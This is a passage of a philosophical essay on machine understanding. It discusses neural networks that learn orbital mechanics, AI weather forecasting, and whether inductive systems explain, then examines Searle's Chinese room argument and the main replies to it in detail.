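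No computer can carry out the method exactly, because that would require knowing which programs will eventually print another symbol, and Turing's work shows that no computer can always determine this. The weights also depend on the programming language. In a language with a single short command for "0101010101 and then zeros", that odd continuation would count as simple. Enough data will outweigh any choice of language, but nobody can say in advance how much is enough. *Induction, Popper, and machine learning* treats the difficulty of choosing suitable starting weights as fatal to the method.

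That seems too harsh for a theoretical ideal, but the method doesn't answer Hume, because it replaces the assumption that nature is uniform with the assumption that short programs deserve more weight. It doesn't provide explanations either. The program with the most weight for a set of orbits might simulate gravity, but the method outputs only predictions, so someone would have to extract the program and read it to find the explanation.

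### What a network learned from orbits

Vafa and colleagues tested whether a network that predicts orbits has learned Newton's law. They simulated 10 million solar systems, each with up to ten planets, and converted the positions to tokens by dividing each coordinate into 7,000 intervals, which gave 20 billion training tokens. They then trained a 109-million-parameter transformer, the type of network behind most language models, to predict the next token.

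The model predicted orbits in unfamiliar solar systems with an R² above 0.9999, where 1 means perfect predictions and 0 means predictions no better than always guessing the average. The researchers then trained it further to predict the force on each planet, giving it the true force at 1% of the points in our own solar system. Its predictions for the other points were poor.

For a larger test they used 10,000 solar systems and a program that searches for a formula to fit a set of numbers. The correct formula is F ∝ m₁m₂/r², where m₁ and m₂ are the two masses and r is the distance between them. For one sample of the network's predictions, the search returned

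F ∝ (sin(1/sin(r − 0.24)) + 1.45) × 1/(1/r + m₂)

For another sample, the procedure returned F ∝ cos(cos(2.19m₁)), which doesn't include distance. The five samples gave five different formulas, all wrong. The same procedure recovered Newton's law every time when the researchers applied it to a simple predictor that had the true masses, positions and velocities.

The researchers included two true forces from each test system in the training data, which left only the effect of distance to work out. This answers the objection that nobody could work out the force from positions alone because a planet's own mass barely affects its orbit. A better objection is that the network didn't need forces to predict the orbits. The simulation ignored the planets' pull on one another, so every orbit was a perfect ellipse, and a network that could continue ellipses would predict all of them.

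Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, found evidence for this explanation. They first identified two problems with the original design. Dividing coordinates into tokens hides which intervals are neighbours, and the trained network had learned this only roughly, with an R² of 0.86. Using ordinary numbers fixes that, but small errors build up until the predicted planet falls into the sun or flies away. Adding a little noise to the positions during training made the network much more stable.

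They then varied how many past positions the network could use. Their simulated orbits had GM = 1 and a time step of 0.2, as in the example above. To find out what the network represented, they checked how accurately a simple linear formula could read various quantities from its internal activity:

| Past positions available | R² for force | R² for the shape of the ellipse |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | about 0.999 | about 0.9 |
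| 100 | about 0.9 | about 0.998 |

The network represented the ellipse, as Kepler would have done, when it was given a long history of positions, and the force when it was given only two. The long history gave more accurate predictions because a fit to many points is less sensitive to noise. In *Transformers don't learn Newton's laws?*, Liu concludes that several models of the world can predict the same data equally well. Liu suggests training on more varied tasks, since fitting ellipses fails for chaotic motion while Newton's laws still apply.

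These results support both Miller and his opponents. A network trained only to predict positions came to represent forces, which is more than curve-fitting. But the researchers chose two positions because they already knew that two are enough under Newton's laws. GM was also always 1, so the network never had to learn how a heavier sun would change an orbit.

### Forecasting the weather

Weather forecasters use both kinds of prediction. A physics-based model starts from an estimate of the current state of the atmosphere and applies equations for the movement of air, heat and moisture in short time steps. This calculation is deductive, but the model also depends on induction, because scientists use observations to adjust how it treats clouds and other features too small for its grid.

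AI models learn from past weather instead. Google DeepMind trained GraphCast on almost four decades of weather records and released it in 2023. GraphCast takes the state of the atmosphere now and six hours ago, predicts the state six hours ahead, and repeats the process. It beat the leading physics-based system on about 90% of the measures its developers tested, and took under a minute to produce a ten-day forecast. In September 2023 it predicted about nine days ahead that Hurricane Lee would reach Nova Scotia, while conventional forecasts settled on this about six days ahead.

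This success is partly due to deduction. The records came from a physics-based model that filled the gaps between past observations, so GraphCast learned from data that already followed the equations fairly closely.

The difference between the two approaches matters most for storms unlike any in the records. In 2025 Qiang Sun, Pedram Hassanzadeh and colleagues trained versions of another AI model, FourCastNet, on data without hurricanes of Category 3 or above. These versions forecast ordinary weather as well as before, but couldn't accurately forecast Category 5 storms. When the researchers removed strong storms from only one ocean region, the model could still forecast them there with some skill, apparently by using what it had learned from strong storms elsewhere.

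### Whether inductive systems can explain

Habaraduwa (2024), in *Inductive Models for Artificial Intelligence Systems are Insufficient without Good Explanations*, argues that systems built by induction predict without explaining. One example is Carl Friedrich Gauss's prediction of where the asteroid Ceres would reappear after astronomers lost it in the Sun's glare in 1801. Gauss adjusted six numbers until an orbit fitted the 22 observations made before it disappeared. Habaraduwa counts this as mere prediction and Kepler's laws as explanation. Vafa and colleagues instead say that Kepler predicted orbits and Newton explained them.

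Both are reasonable, because some explanations let us answer more what-if questions than others. With Kepler's laws, we can work out where Ceres would have reappeared if it had been on a wider orbit, but not what would happen if the Sun were heavier.

Habaraduwa's stronger argument is that explanations apply to cases nobody has observed. A system that had learned only from past sunrises would predict that they will continue for ever, whereas astronomers can predict the death of the Sun, which nobody has seen. General relativity likewise predicted black holes before anyone observed one. The hurricane experiment shows the same weakness in a working AI model.

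Predictive success is still some evidence that a system has captured something real. Philosophers often argue that the success of science would be a miracle if its theories weren't roughly true. In *Does the no miracles argument apply to AI?*, Rowbottom, Peden and Curtis-Trudel (2024) argue that if this argument is sound, it applies equally to systems such as AlphaFold2, which predicts the shapes of proteins. The orbit experiments suggest a limit to the argument, since success may show that a network represents something true about orbits, but not whether it represents the ellipse or the force that produces it.

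The claim that inductive systems can't explain is therefore too strong. How a system learned doesn't determine what it learned. A language model trained on physics textbooks can write out the Newtonian calculation and redo it for a heavier sun, but it may still fail to recognize where the law applies. Vafa and colleagues gave three language models from 2025 the positions of a planet and ten values of the force on it, without saying that the values were forces. Their training data had covered Newton's law many times, but most of their predictions for the remaining values were poor. They resembled Strevens's physics student, who knew the right explanation but couldn't apply it to a new exercise.

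## Searle's Chinese room argument

Those three language models failed because they didn't recognise where a familiar law applied. Even if they had applied it perfectly, Searle would still have doubted that they understood it. He thought a program could answer every question as well as an expert without understanding a word. He first argued this about programs that answered questions about hamburgers.

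### Schank's restaurant stories

In the 1970s, Schank's group wrote programs to answer questions about things a story leaves unsaid. Searle gives two stories as examples. In one, a man orders a hamburger in a restaurant, it arrives burnt, and he storms out without paying or leaving a tip. In the other, he is very pleased with the hamburger and gives the waitress a large tip. Neither story mentions whether he ate the hamburger, but any reader can tell that he ate it only in the second.

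Schank's programs could do this too, because the programmers had given them "scripts", descriptions of what usually happens in a familiar situation. In a restaurant, a customer normally orders, eats, pays and leaves. A program that matches a story to this script can fill in a step that the story leaves out, or detect that something went wrong before that step.

In 1978 Schank wrote that one of these programs, SAM, understood stories about subjects it had knowledge of. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he meant that SAM could build a chain of causes representing the events in a story. SAM may well have understood stories in that limited sense.

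Searle was attacking a bolder view, strong AI, though he added in a note that he wasn't attributing it to Schank. On this view, the machine literally understands the story, as a person would, and its program explains how people understand stories. Searle had no objection to "weak AI", the view that computers are useful tools for studying the mind because they let researchers state and test theories more precisely. By 2015 Schank had come closer to Searle's position, and held that no computer can understand what someone tells it.

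### The room

Searle suggests testing a theory of the mind by imagining that your own mind works the way the theory says all minds do. He imagines himself locked in a room. He knows no Chinese and couldn't even tell Chinese writing from Japanese. People outside give him three batches of Chinese symbols, along with rules in English for matching symbols from different batches by their shapes and for choosing which symbols to hand back. Unknown to him, the people outside call the first batch a script, the second a story and the third questions. They call the symbols he hands back answers, and the English rules the program.

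Eventually Searle gets so good at following the rules, and the programmers get so good at writing them, that nobody outside can tell his answers from those of a native speaker. He is also given stories and questions in English, and from outside his answers in both languages look equally good. But he answers the English questions because he knows what hamburgers are and what happened to the one in the story, while in Chinese he knows only which symbol to write after which. He concludes that he understands nothing of the Chinese stories, and that Schank's computer doesn't either, because it has nothing that he lacks.

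Searle accepts that understanding comes in degrees. He understood French less well than English, and German less well than French. But he thinks a computer's understanding is zero, like that of a car or an adding machine.

Searle is more cautious about whether Schank's program explains human understanding. He admits that he hasn't ruled out that people use something like it when they follow a story, and argues only that nobody has given a reason to think they do. He has the whole program for the Chinese stories but doesn't understand them, and although he understands everything in the English stories, there is no sign that he does so by running a program.

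Others had imagined similar cases before Searle. Gottfried Leibniz, the German philosopher and mathematician, asked his readers to picture a thinking machine enlarged until they could walk into it like a mill. They would see parts pushing one another, he wrote, but nothing that could explain a perception. In Turing's paper machine for playing chess, a person carried out a program without knowing what it was for. In "The Game", a 1961 story by the Soviet writer Anatoly Dneprov, 1,400 mathematics students in a stadium spend four hours passing binary numbers to their neighbours. The next day they learn that they have translated a sentence from Portuguese into Russian.

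Searle's thought experiment avoids weaknesses in those of Leibniz and Dneprov. A visitor to Leibniz's mill sees the parts only from outside and might not recognise a thought even if she were looking at one. Dneprov's students each do only a tiny share of the work. Searle imagines doing all of it himself, and he can report whether he understands.

### The narrow argument

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy summarises Searle's original argument as a *reductio*, which refutes a view by deriving something false from it:

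1. If strong AI is true, there is a program for Chinese such that anything that runs it comes to understand Chinese.
2. I could run that program without coming to understand Chinese.
3. Therefore, strong AI is false.

The argument is valid, so a critic has to reject one of the premises. The second premise combines two claims, that a person could run the program and that running it wouldn't make him understand Chinese.

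The first of these claims follows almost directly from the definition of an effective method, which a person can in principle carry out by hand. It therefore applies to every program, however sophisticated, which is why Searle could say that no advance in technology would affect his argument.

In practice, nobody could run a modern language model by hand. Suppose a model has 100 billion parameters and producing a token takes one multiplication and one addition per parameter. At one operation per second, a person would need about 6,300 years to produce each token.

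In *Fast Thinking*, the American philosopher Daniel Dennett (1987) argued that a creature that works out what is happening around it too slowly can't look after itself, and so isn't intelligent in any practical sense. He thought electronic computers might never be fast enough to match a person. He cited an estimate that the brain performs 10¹⁵ operations per second, about 100,000 times as many as the best parallel computers of the time. A single AI chip can now perform more than 10¹⁵ operations per second, although Dennett warned that the estimate for the brain might be far too low.

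But Searle's argument is about understanding, not speed. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that meeting aliens who thought a thousand times faster than we do wouldn't show that we don't understand our own languages. The room's slowness does give us a reason to be wary of our intuitions about the room, since nobody has experienced anything like it.

The other claim is that the man wouldn't understand Chinese. Searle finds this obvious. The philosopher Larry Hauser objects that someone might think he understands nothing and be mistaken. But Searle can rely on more than how things seem to the man. If a friend asked the man in English what the Chinese story was about, he couldn't even say that it was about food, so it is hard to believe that he understands it.

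The first premise is unclear about what is supposed to do the understanding. Schank's 1978 paper attributes understanding to the computer in its title but to the program in its text. If running the program creates understanding in something other than the man, such as the whole system of man, rules and paper, his ignorance of Chinese doesn't refute strong AI.

### The broad argument

Searle (1984), in *Beer Cans & Meat Machines*, a lecture for BBC radio, gives another argument, which doesn't depend on who or what is in the room. The beer cans illustrate what he thought his opponents had to accept, namely that a computer built from old beer cans and powered by windmills would have a mind if it ran the right program. The argument has three premises:

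1. Programs are purely formal, or syntactic.
2. Minds have contents, or semantics.
3. Syntax is not sufficient for semantics.

It follows that no program is sufficient by itself for a mind.

Searle considers the first premise true by definition. Programmers specify a program's steps as operations on symbols such as 0 and 1, which need not stand for numbers or anything else. He thinks the second is an obvious fact. Someone thinking about Kansas City or wishing for a cold beer has a thought that is about something.

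The third premise is the one the Chinese room supports. A single case is enough, because if the man has all the syntax and still lacks the semantics, syntax isn't sufficient for semantics. But this makes the broad argument no stronger than the narrow one, because anyone who thinks that something other than the man might understand Chinese can say that this other thing has the semantics.

Searle also defends the third premise as a conceptual truth, and says that the story of the room only reminds us of it. Dennett accordingly calls the room an "intuition pump" and treats the three premises as the real argument.

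The third premise is convincing as a claim about symbols on paper. The proof that a lamp's fuse doesn't work also served as a proof that Bob isn't in the office, and logicians always have to supply an interpretation separately from the rules. But one thing can be sufficient for another even if the two concepts are different. The concept of heat isn't the concept of moving molecules, yet making a gas's molecules move faster is enough to make it hotter.

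The philosopher William Rapaport has long argued that understanding is a kind of syntactic structure in which words are linked to internal representations of concepts. His view may be wrong, but it isn't self-contradictory, so Searle can't refute it just by distinguishing syntax from semantics.

### What Searle does not claim

Searle denies only that anything could think solely because it runs the right program. He accepts that machines can think, since he considers brains to be machines and thinks they obviously think. He also accepts that an artificial machine would presumably think if engineers copied a person molecule for molecule, and that Martians might think even if their heads contained only green slime. He even accepts that digital computers can think, but only in a trivial sense, because in his view anything at all, including us, can be described as a computer running some program.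 The pen on his desk, for example, can be described as running the program "Stay there".

In the lecture, Searle adds the premise that brains cause minds. He infers that anything else that causes a mind must have causal powers at least equal to the brain's, just as a diesel engine must be at least as powerful as a petrol engine to drive the same car at the same speed. He doesn't say what these powers are, so engineers can't use the inference to find out whether a machine has them. In a letter to The New York Review of Books, Chalmers complained that Searle's appeal to the right causal powers was "true, but trivial and entirely unhelpful", though Searle had himself called the inference trivial.

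Searle also sets no limit on what machines can do. He assumes that the man in the room answers as well as a native speaker. Dreyfus had expected digital computers to fail at tasks they can now do, but Searle made no such prediction. His argument is compatible with an AI agent solving 49 out of 50 physics problems and with a language model helping to prove the Riemann hypothesis.

Searle would describe such systems as simulating understanding, and he thinks a simulation is never the thing it simulates. A simulated rainstorm leaves nobody wet, and a simulated fire doesn't burn the house down. However, this comparison works only if understanding is like rain and not like a proof, since a program that simulates a mathematician writing out a proof produces a real proof.

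Searle would answer that the proof means something only to the people who read it. He writes that a computer may print "4" when someone types "2 plus 2 equals?", but it has no idea that "4" means 4. That may be true, but the argument was supposed to establish it, so it can't also be a reason to accept the comparison with rain.

### From understanding to consciousness

In 1980 Searle wrote mostly about understanding and intentionality, the property of being about something. By 2010 he said the same argument showed that running a program isn't enough for "consciousness or intentionality". He connected the two by holding that a mental state has intentionality of its own only if it is at least potentially conscious. The philosopher Terry Horgan agrees and considers this connection the argument's real lesson.

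The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that the original argument doesn't directly support the new conclusion. The man in the room is conscious and lacks only an understanding of Chinese. Even if understanding requires consciousness, something that doesn't understand may still be conscious. Driving requires being awake, but we can't conclude that people who can't drive are asleep. A robot might be conscious in the way a dog is, with desires and beliefs, but understand no language.

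It is also doubtful that understanding requires consciousness. People don't try to find out what toddlers and dogs experience before saying that they understand some words. The encyclopedia describes a stranger case, in which someone hears the question "What is the sum of 5 and 7?" and correctly answers "12", but consciously experiences hearing and understanding "What is the sum of 10 and 14?" If understanding consists in conscious experience, she misunderstood the question. It seems at least as natural to say that she understood it and had an odd experience.

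Searle can reply that she is still conscious of some meaning, whereas a computer is conscious of none. The example doesn't rule that out, but it suggests that this experience isn't what makes her response an answer to the question about 5 and 7. If Searle is right, nobody can show that a machine understands a sentence without first showing that the machine could be conscious.

### Whether a running program is purely formal

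The premise that programs are purely formal is true of a program's text, but nobody had claimed that the text understands stories. Dennett points out that a program lying on a shelf can't even add 2 and 2. A running program is a physical process in which voltages change other voltages. Margaret Boden, a British philosopher and cognitive scientist, argued that programs have a "toehold in semantics" because they make machines do things. For example, an instruction might turn a dot on the screen red or make a car change gear, whether or not anybody interprets it.

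Chalmers has a parody of the broad argument, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports:

1. Recipes are syntactic.
2. Syntax is not sufficient for crumbliness.
3. Cakes are crumbly.
4. Therefore, following a recipe is not sufficient for making a cake.

The conclusion is false, because someone who follows the recipe produces a crumbly object even though the recipe isn't crumbly.

Searle had already given a reason to resist this kind of comparison. The same program can run on silicon chips, water pipes or a computer made from a roll of toilet paper and a pile of small stones, which the computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum had shown how to build. The program therefore can't guarantee the properties of any one material. A recipe, by contrast, specifies its ingredients, so someone who used sand instead of flour wouldn't be following it.

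This is a good reply to the parody, but it doesn't show that a running program is purely formal. Machines running the same program share the way each state causes the next, as well as a set of symbols. Dennett thinks organising these causes is "precisely what could give something a mind". Searle thinks the program contributes only the power to produce its own next step. Both accept that programming changes which states of a machine cause which others. They disagree about whether any such pattern of causes could be enough for a mind, and calling programs "formal" doesn't settle that.

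### The wall that runs a word processor

A decade after his original paper, Searle decided that he had conceded too much by allowing that computers have syntax. In *Is the Brain a Digital Computer?*, he argues that nothing in a circuit is a 0 or a 1 until somebody decides to count one voltage as 0 and another as 1. A carburettor, by contrast, is defined by the physical effect it produces, so nobody could make one out of pigeons, whereas trained pigeons could in principle serve as a computer.

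Searle concludes that a physical process is a computation only relative to someone who treats it as one. He then argues that, on the standard definition, almost anything could count as a computer running almost any program. His example is the wall behind him, which has so many moving molecules that some pattern in their movements must match the steps of WordStar, an early word processor. If so, the claim that the brain is a computer has no clear meaning and so can't even be false.

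Searle now says that a person working through a program really follows its rules, while an electronic computer only behaves as if it does. The man in the room is therefore less like a computer than he first seemed. This change does not undermine the narrow argument, because it targets strong AI, which counts both the man and the computer as running the program.

Hilary Putnam gave a more precise version of the argument about the wall, which Chalmers (1996) explains and then criticises in *Does a Rock Implement Every Finite-State Automaton?* Take a rock between 12:00 and 12:07, and a simple machine that alternates between two states, A and B. The rock is never in exactly the same physical state twice, so we can label the range of states it passes through in each minute, from s₁ to s₇. Let A stand for s₁, s₃, s₅ or s₇, and B for s₂, s₄ or s₆. Described this way, the rock goes through ABABABA,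 as the machine does. Putnam argued that, by the same method, any ordinary object runs any program of this type.

Chalmers replies that an object has to do more than go through the right sequence once. Whenever it is in state A, it would have to go on to state B. If the sun had come out at 12:03, the rock might have entered some state that isn't on either list. The object also needs states for the parts of the program it didn't use. If someone using WordStar had typed K instead of J, a K would have appeared on the screen, but we have no reason to think that the molecules in the wall would have moved to match. Ned Block also objects that Searle ignores what would have happened under other conditions. John Haugeland adds that a system must be able to write its symbols and read them back reliably, which rules out patterns that someone just picks out in a wall.

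These what-if conditions solve only part of the problem. Chalmers shows that any object containing a reliable clock and a dial that stays where it is put meets them for every simple machine that takes no input. He therefore also requires that the object's state consist of separate parts, each in its own region, and that each part change in response to the others as the program specifies.

An object could fake this if every part kept a record of the earlier states of all the parts. With three parts, the record would triple in size at every step and reach about 5 × 10⁴⁷ times its original size after 100 steps. No real object could do this, but Chalmers admits that his definition would wrongly count one that did.

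Searle accepted that a stricter definition of computation could probably exclude the wall, but he thought the deeper problem would remain. A rock shaped like a chair functions as a chair only for someone who uses it as one, and he thought the same was true of computers.

That may be right about the word "computer", but a defender of strong AI doesn't need the word. She can say that having a mind depends on having a certain pattern of causes, which an object has or lacks regardless of what anyone calls the object. Chalmers agrees with Searle that most objects have several such patterns and that observers choose which to describe, but observers don't choose which patterns an object has.

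In *Counterfactuals cannot count*, Bishop (2002) defends a weaker version of Putnam's result, that over a limited time any object open to outside influences goes through the same sequence of states as a computer does on one particular run. If the computer is in pain during that run, it is hard to see how its pain could depend on what it would have done with an input it never received. If the pain doesn't depend on that, then a rock that goes through the same states should be in pain too.

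This is a serious difficulty for anyone who thinks running a program is enough for consciousness. It is much less serious for understanding, which does seem to depend on how a system would have responded to different input. A recording of one side of a Chinese conversation doesn't understand the questions, because it would play the same answers whatever anyone asked.

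## Whether the whole system could understand

Unlike a recording, the Chinese room would give sensible answers to questions nobody had asked before. The man inside doesn't understand Chinese, but he is only one part of the system that produces the answers, along with the rules, the stock of symbols and the notes he makes along the way. Perhaps the whole system understands Chinese. Searle calls this the systems reply.

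Supporters of the systems reply compare the man to a computer's central processing unit, the chip that carries out instructions. In *The Mind as the Software of the Brain*, Block points out that this chip is just one of a computer's many components. If engineers ever build a computer that thinks, its processor won't think by itself but will be part of a system that thinks.

### Memorising the rulebook

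Searle thought it absurd that a man who doesn't understand Chinese could, together with some bits of paper, make up a system that does. To argue against it, he imagined the man memorising the rules and symbols, doing all the calculations in his head, and working outdoors. Everything in the system is then inside the man, but he still has no idea which Chinese word means "hamburger". Searle concluded that if the man doesn't understand Chinese, the system can't either, because it is just a part of him.

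In *The Curious Case of the Chinese Gym*, Copeland finds a gap in both versions of the argument. In the original version, Searle infers that the system doesn't understand Chinese because the man inside it doesn't. But Bill the cleaner may never have sold pyjamas to Korea even though the company he works for has. Copeland concludes only that the man's ignorance doesn't settle whether the system understands Chinese. He doesn't claim that it does, and he doesn't believe that Schank's program SAM understood its stories.

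When the man memorises everything, the system becomes part of him, so Searle needs a different premise, that if a person can't do something, no part of that person can. Copeland imagines that AI researchers kidnap a man, program a small area of his brain to prove theorems in tense logic (the logic of past and future), and connect it to a screen. The man sees the proofs but doesn't understand them. He can't prove the theorems, but a part of him can. Searle could reply that this man can prove them without realising it, but then the man who memorised the rulebook might also understand Chinese without realising it.

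In *The Chinese Room Argument: Dead but Not Yet Buried*, the computer scientist Robert Damper finds these examples unconvincing. He argues that companies are a poor model for a room because company law creates them to act on people's behalf, and he calls the kidnapping "totally implausible". Neither objection saves Searle's argument, since even an odd counterexample can show that a general premise is false.

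Searle would do better to reply that the kidnapping case is about proving theorems, which he thinks a machine can do without understanding them. His premise might still be true of understanding, but he gives no reason to think so. Copeland also notes that Searle found nothing odd in saying that his brain understands English, so Searle can't object to the very idea that part of a person understands something.

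### Two systems in one body

Searle considered the possibility that the man contains two subsystems, one for English and one for Chinese. He replied that they aren't remotely alike, because the English one knows that the stories are about restaurants and hamburgers, while the Chinese one knows only that "squiggle squiggle" comes before "squoggle squoggle".

Block would say that this describes what the man is aware of as he follows the rules, and that the Chinese system may have thoughts of its own. Memorising the library hides the other components but doesn't remove them. When the program moves a number between registers, the man now copies it from one place in his memory to another instead of from one piece of paper to another. He still does the processor's job, and he also simulates all the other components.

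Block illustrates this by imagining that you simulate a Chinese speaker as an office job. From nine to five you respond to everything as the program specifies. If someone speaks to you in English, you ask them, in Chinese, to speak Chinese. At five you stop, and Chinese means nothing to you again. If the Chinese speaker decides to become a magician, his plans have to wait until you are back at work. You can resign if the program requires you to board a flight to China, and if you leave to become a magician yourself, the Chinese speaker disappears.

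You and the Chinese speaker have different plans, and his existence depends on your work schedule. Block thinks Searle infers that the Chinese speaker has no thoughts merely because you aren't aware of any. That doesn't follow, and Block adds that in real cases of multiple personality, one personality is often unaware of the others. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports a similar criticism from Haugeland. Searle asks what it would be like to carry out, consciously and step by step, the operations that produce another mind. The answer would describe the person doing the work, not the mind the work might produce.

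Searle also thought the systems reply would attribute understanding to too many things. If a subsystem understands because it has the right input, output and program, then his stomach might understand too, since we can describe digestion as information processing. Objecting that food isn't information doesn't help, because the Chinese symbols aren't information to the man in the room either.

But the stomach does nothing like answering questions. If someone changes the story so that the hamburger arrives perfectly cooked, the Chinese system changes its answer about whether the man ate it. Nobody knows how to interpret digestion as answers in a way that would keep working for new stories. The same what-if test ruled out the wall as a word processor.

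Searle's remaining objection is that the systems reply assumes what it should prove. As far as he could tell, the only reason to think the system understands is that it passes the Turing test, and he disputes that passing is enough. Copeland agrees with him about this. The cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad, whom Damper quotes, calls the idea of a second understander inside Searle "ad hoc" and says that such speculations "show only that the CRA [Chinese room argument] is not a proof".

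Damper thinks Searle's critics would heartily agree with that, and they should. Searle claimed that no program could be enough for understanding, so a critic only has to describe a possibility that Searle hasn't ruled out. To show that a particular machine does understand, a critic would need a further argument, which the systems reply doesn't provide.

### Virtual minds

Schank's programs answered questions about other people's meals. The philosopher David Cole asks what would happen if someone instead asked the room, in Chinese, "How tall are you?" or "What did you have for breakfast?" The program might answer that it is 1.6 metres tall and had noodles. That isn't true of the room or of Searle, who may be taller and have eaten something else. So if anyone in there understands the questions, it must be someone other than Searle or the room itself.

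In 1980, Marvin Minsky, and separately Aaron Sloman and Monica Croucher, suggested something like what is now called the virtual mind reply. On this view, running a program can create a new mind, distinct from both the man and the whole system. On the systems reply, by contrast, the system itself understands Chinese. Supporters of the virtual mind reply compare the system to a games console, which can produce one character who is clever and speaks Chinese and another who is stupid and speaks only English, but is not itself either character.

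Cole has an argument for preferring the virtual mind reply. Suppose the man runs a single program that answers Chinese questions as one person and Korean questions as another. We can call them Chen and Kim. Chen remembers a childhood in Shanghai and says she knows no Korean. Kim remembers a childhood in Busan and says he knows no Chinese. Suppose, for the sake of argument, that running the program does create understanding and that both are right about which languages they know. Then:

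1. Chen understands Chinese, and Kim doesn't.
2. So Chen and Kim are not the same person.
3. If Chen and Kim were both identical to the system, they would be identical to each other.
4. So at least one of them isn't the system. Nothing favours one over the other, so it is reasonable to conclude that neither is.

Neither mind is the man, who understands no Chinese or Korean. Cole concludes that minds are more abstract than the physical things that produce them. A simpler reason, given in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, is that some computers weigh six pounds and have stereo speakers, but no mind does.

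The argument is weakest in assuming that Chen and Kim are right about themselves. An actor who spoke both languages could play both parts and, in each role, deny knowing the other language, yet there would be only one person, who understood both. To tell the two cases apart, we would have to look inside the program and find out whether what Chen knows is available when Kim answers. A language model can also play both parts, and it uses the same parameters for each, which makes it look more like the actor.

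If the two sets of memories were separate, the idea of two minds in one body wouldn't be so strange. Roger Sperry studied people whose surgeons had cut the main connection between the halves of their brains, and his experiments suggest that one brain can sometimes support two centres of consciousness.

Harnad scorned the virtual mind reply as a desperate resort to metaphysics. Penrose objected by imagining the room enlarged to the size of India, with Indians doing all the processing. He found it very implausible that their work would produce some "disembodied 'understanding'" that had no effect on their own consciousness.

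Cole has an opposing thought experiment in which each neuron in his brain is conscious and thinks only in Chinese. The neurons know that their neighbours douse them with chemicals and that they squirt chemicals back. They would find it ridiculous that this squirting produced someone who understood English, but they would be wrong. The people in Penrose's example could be wrong too. But we already know that neurons can produce understanding, and we don't know this about crowds of people passing symbols to one another. So Cole's story is a good reason to distrust Penrose's intuition, but not to adopt the opposite one.

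### Copying a Chinese speaker's brain

The programs considered so far work with symbols for words and numbers. Some of Searle's critics proposed a program that instead simulates every neuron firing in a Chinese speaker's brain while she reads a story and answers questions about it. They argued that if she understands the story, a machine that goes through the same steps must understand it too.

Searle thought this brain-simulator reply was odd coming from supporters of strong AI, who had said that the mind is like a program and the brain like its hardware, so nobody needs to study the brain to explain the mind. He answered it by imagining the man operating a set of water pipes in which each connection corresponds to a synapse, a junction between neurons. When Chinese symbols arrive, the man looks up which valves to turn, and after the right "firings" an answer comes out at the far end. Searle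 says that neither the man nor the pipes understand Chinese. To anyone who thinks they understand it together, he replies that the man could run the pipes in his imagination and still not understand Chinese.

The water-pipe example is weaker than the original room because the man in the room could report that he didn't understand the stories, but the pipes can't report anything. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that Searle now relies on the intuition behind Leibniz's mill, that waterworks aren't the kind of thing that understands. The inventor Ray Kurzweil replied that the same reasoning would show that brains don't understand either, because a change in the concentration of a chemical at a synapse means no more by itself than a change in the flow of water.

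In 1990 Searle extended his argument to neural networks with a "Chinese gym", a hall full of English speakers who each do the job of one unit in a network. In Copeland's more detailed description, the players pass each other green tokens, which encourage a player to switch on, and red tokens, which discourage it. A player switches on only if the number of green tokens received minus the number of red reaches a set threshold. During training, somebody shouts out changes to the numbers of tokens the players pass. No player learns any Chinese, and Searle concludes that neither the gym nor the network it imitates could understand Chinese.

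Copeland finds two mistakes here. Searle again infers that the whole doesn't understand because its parts don't, and he then infers that the real network doesn't understand because a simulation of it doesn't. Searle himself had warned that a simulated storm doesn't make anyone wet. By the same reasoning, a simulated network might lack an understanding that the real network has.

The point about simulation is less useful for defending today's AI. Copeland accepts that an exact simulation of a computation is that same computation, although he doubts that people with tokens could exactly simulate a network with as many as a thousand million million connections. A language model is a computation, so if the people in the gym did all its arithmetic correctly, they would be running the model itself. Anyone who thinks that running the model is enough for understanding must accept that the gym would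 understand too.

### Replacing neurons one at a time

In 1980 the psychologist Zenon Pylyshyn put a different case to Searle, in which surgeons gradually replace the cells in your brain with chips that respond to every input just as the cells did. On Searle's view, Pylyshyn said, you would probably go on speaking exactly as you do now, "except that you would eventually stop meaning anything by it".

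The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy combines this with the Chinese room. A man called Otto has a disease that disables one of his neurons, so surgeons put an artificial neuron next to it, which Searle controls by radio from his room. When Otto's other neurons stimulate the artificial one, a light comes on in the room. Searle follows his program and works some switches, and the artificial neuron releases the chemicals that the real one would have released. The rest of Otto's brain works as before. As the disease spreads, Searle takes over more and more neurons. The question is whether Otto would notice anything and, if so, when.

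Otto might no longer understand at the end, even though it is hard to believe that he would stop understanding at any particular neuron. A man can go bald even though no single hair makes the difference. A harder question for Searle is what it would be like for Otto's understanding to fade. In *The Rediscovery of the Mind* (1992), Searle imagined a patient who goes blind as chips replace his brain, and who hears his own voice say, against his will, that he can see a red object.

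This patient thinks "I'm going blind", which he would not have thought with his original neurons. But each chip does what the neuron it replaced would have done, so the pattern of activity in his brain is the same as if he could still see. Searle would have to say that the new thought makes no difference to that pattern, and so cannot affect anything the patient says or does.

Explanatory understanding makes Searle's position even harder to accept. After the last operation, Otto could still explain why a flagpole's shadow is ten metres long and work out what would happen to it if someone cut a metre off the pole. If he no longer understood any of this, no one, including Otto, could discover this by questioning him.

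However, Otto's story supports a narrower claim than strong AI. His artificial neurons keep the connections that the real ones had, while an ordinary computer simulating his brain would store each neuron's state as numbers in memory and update them with a few processors. Someone could believe that Otto still understands but doubt that the computer does. The story also assumes that an artificial neuron can do everything important that a real one does, which Searle's defenders dispute.

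### The brain's causal powers

Searle thought that intentionality was a biological product, like milk. Nobody expects a computer simulation of lactation to produce milk, or a simulation of photosynthesis to produce sugar. He allowed that some other chemistry might also produce intentionality, but thought that toilet paper, stones and water pipes were "the wrong kind of stuff". He accused supporters of strong AI of a hidden dualism, because they treat the mind as having no essential connection with the brain.

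As with the simulated rainstorm, the comparison works for only some kinds of thing. Sugar has to contain particular atoms, but an artificial heart pumps blood without containing any muscle. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Chalmers proposes that a simulation of something is the real thing whenever being that thing depends only on how its parts are organised. Searle assumes that understanding is like making sugar, but the Chinese room argument can't establish this without relying on the intuition that the whole system doesn't understand.

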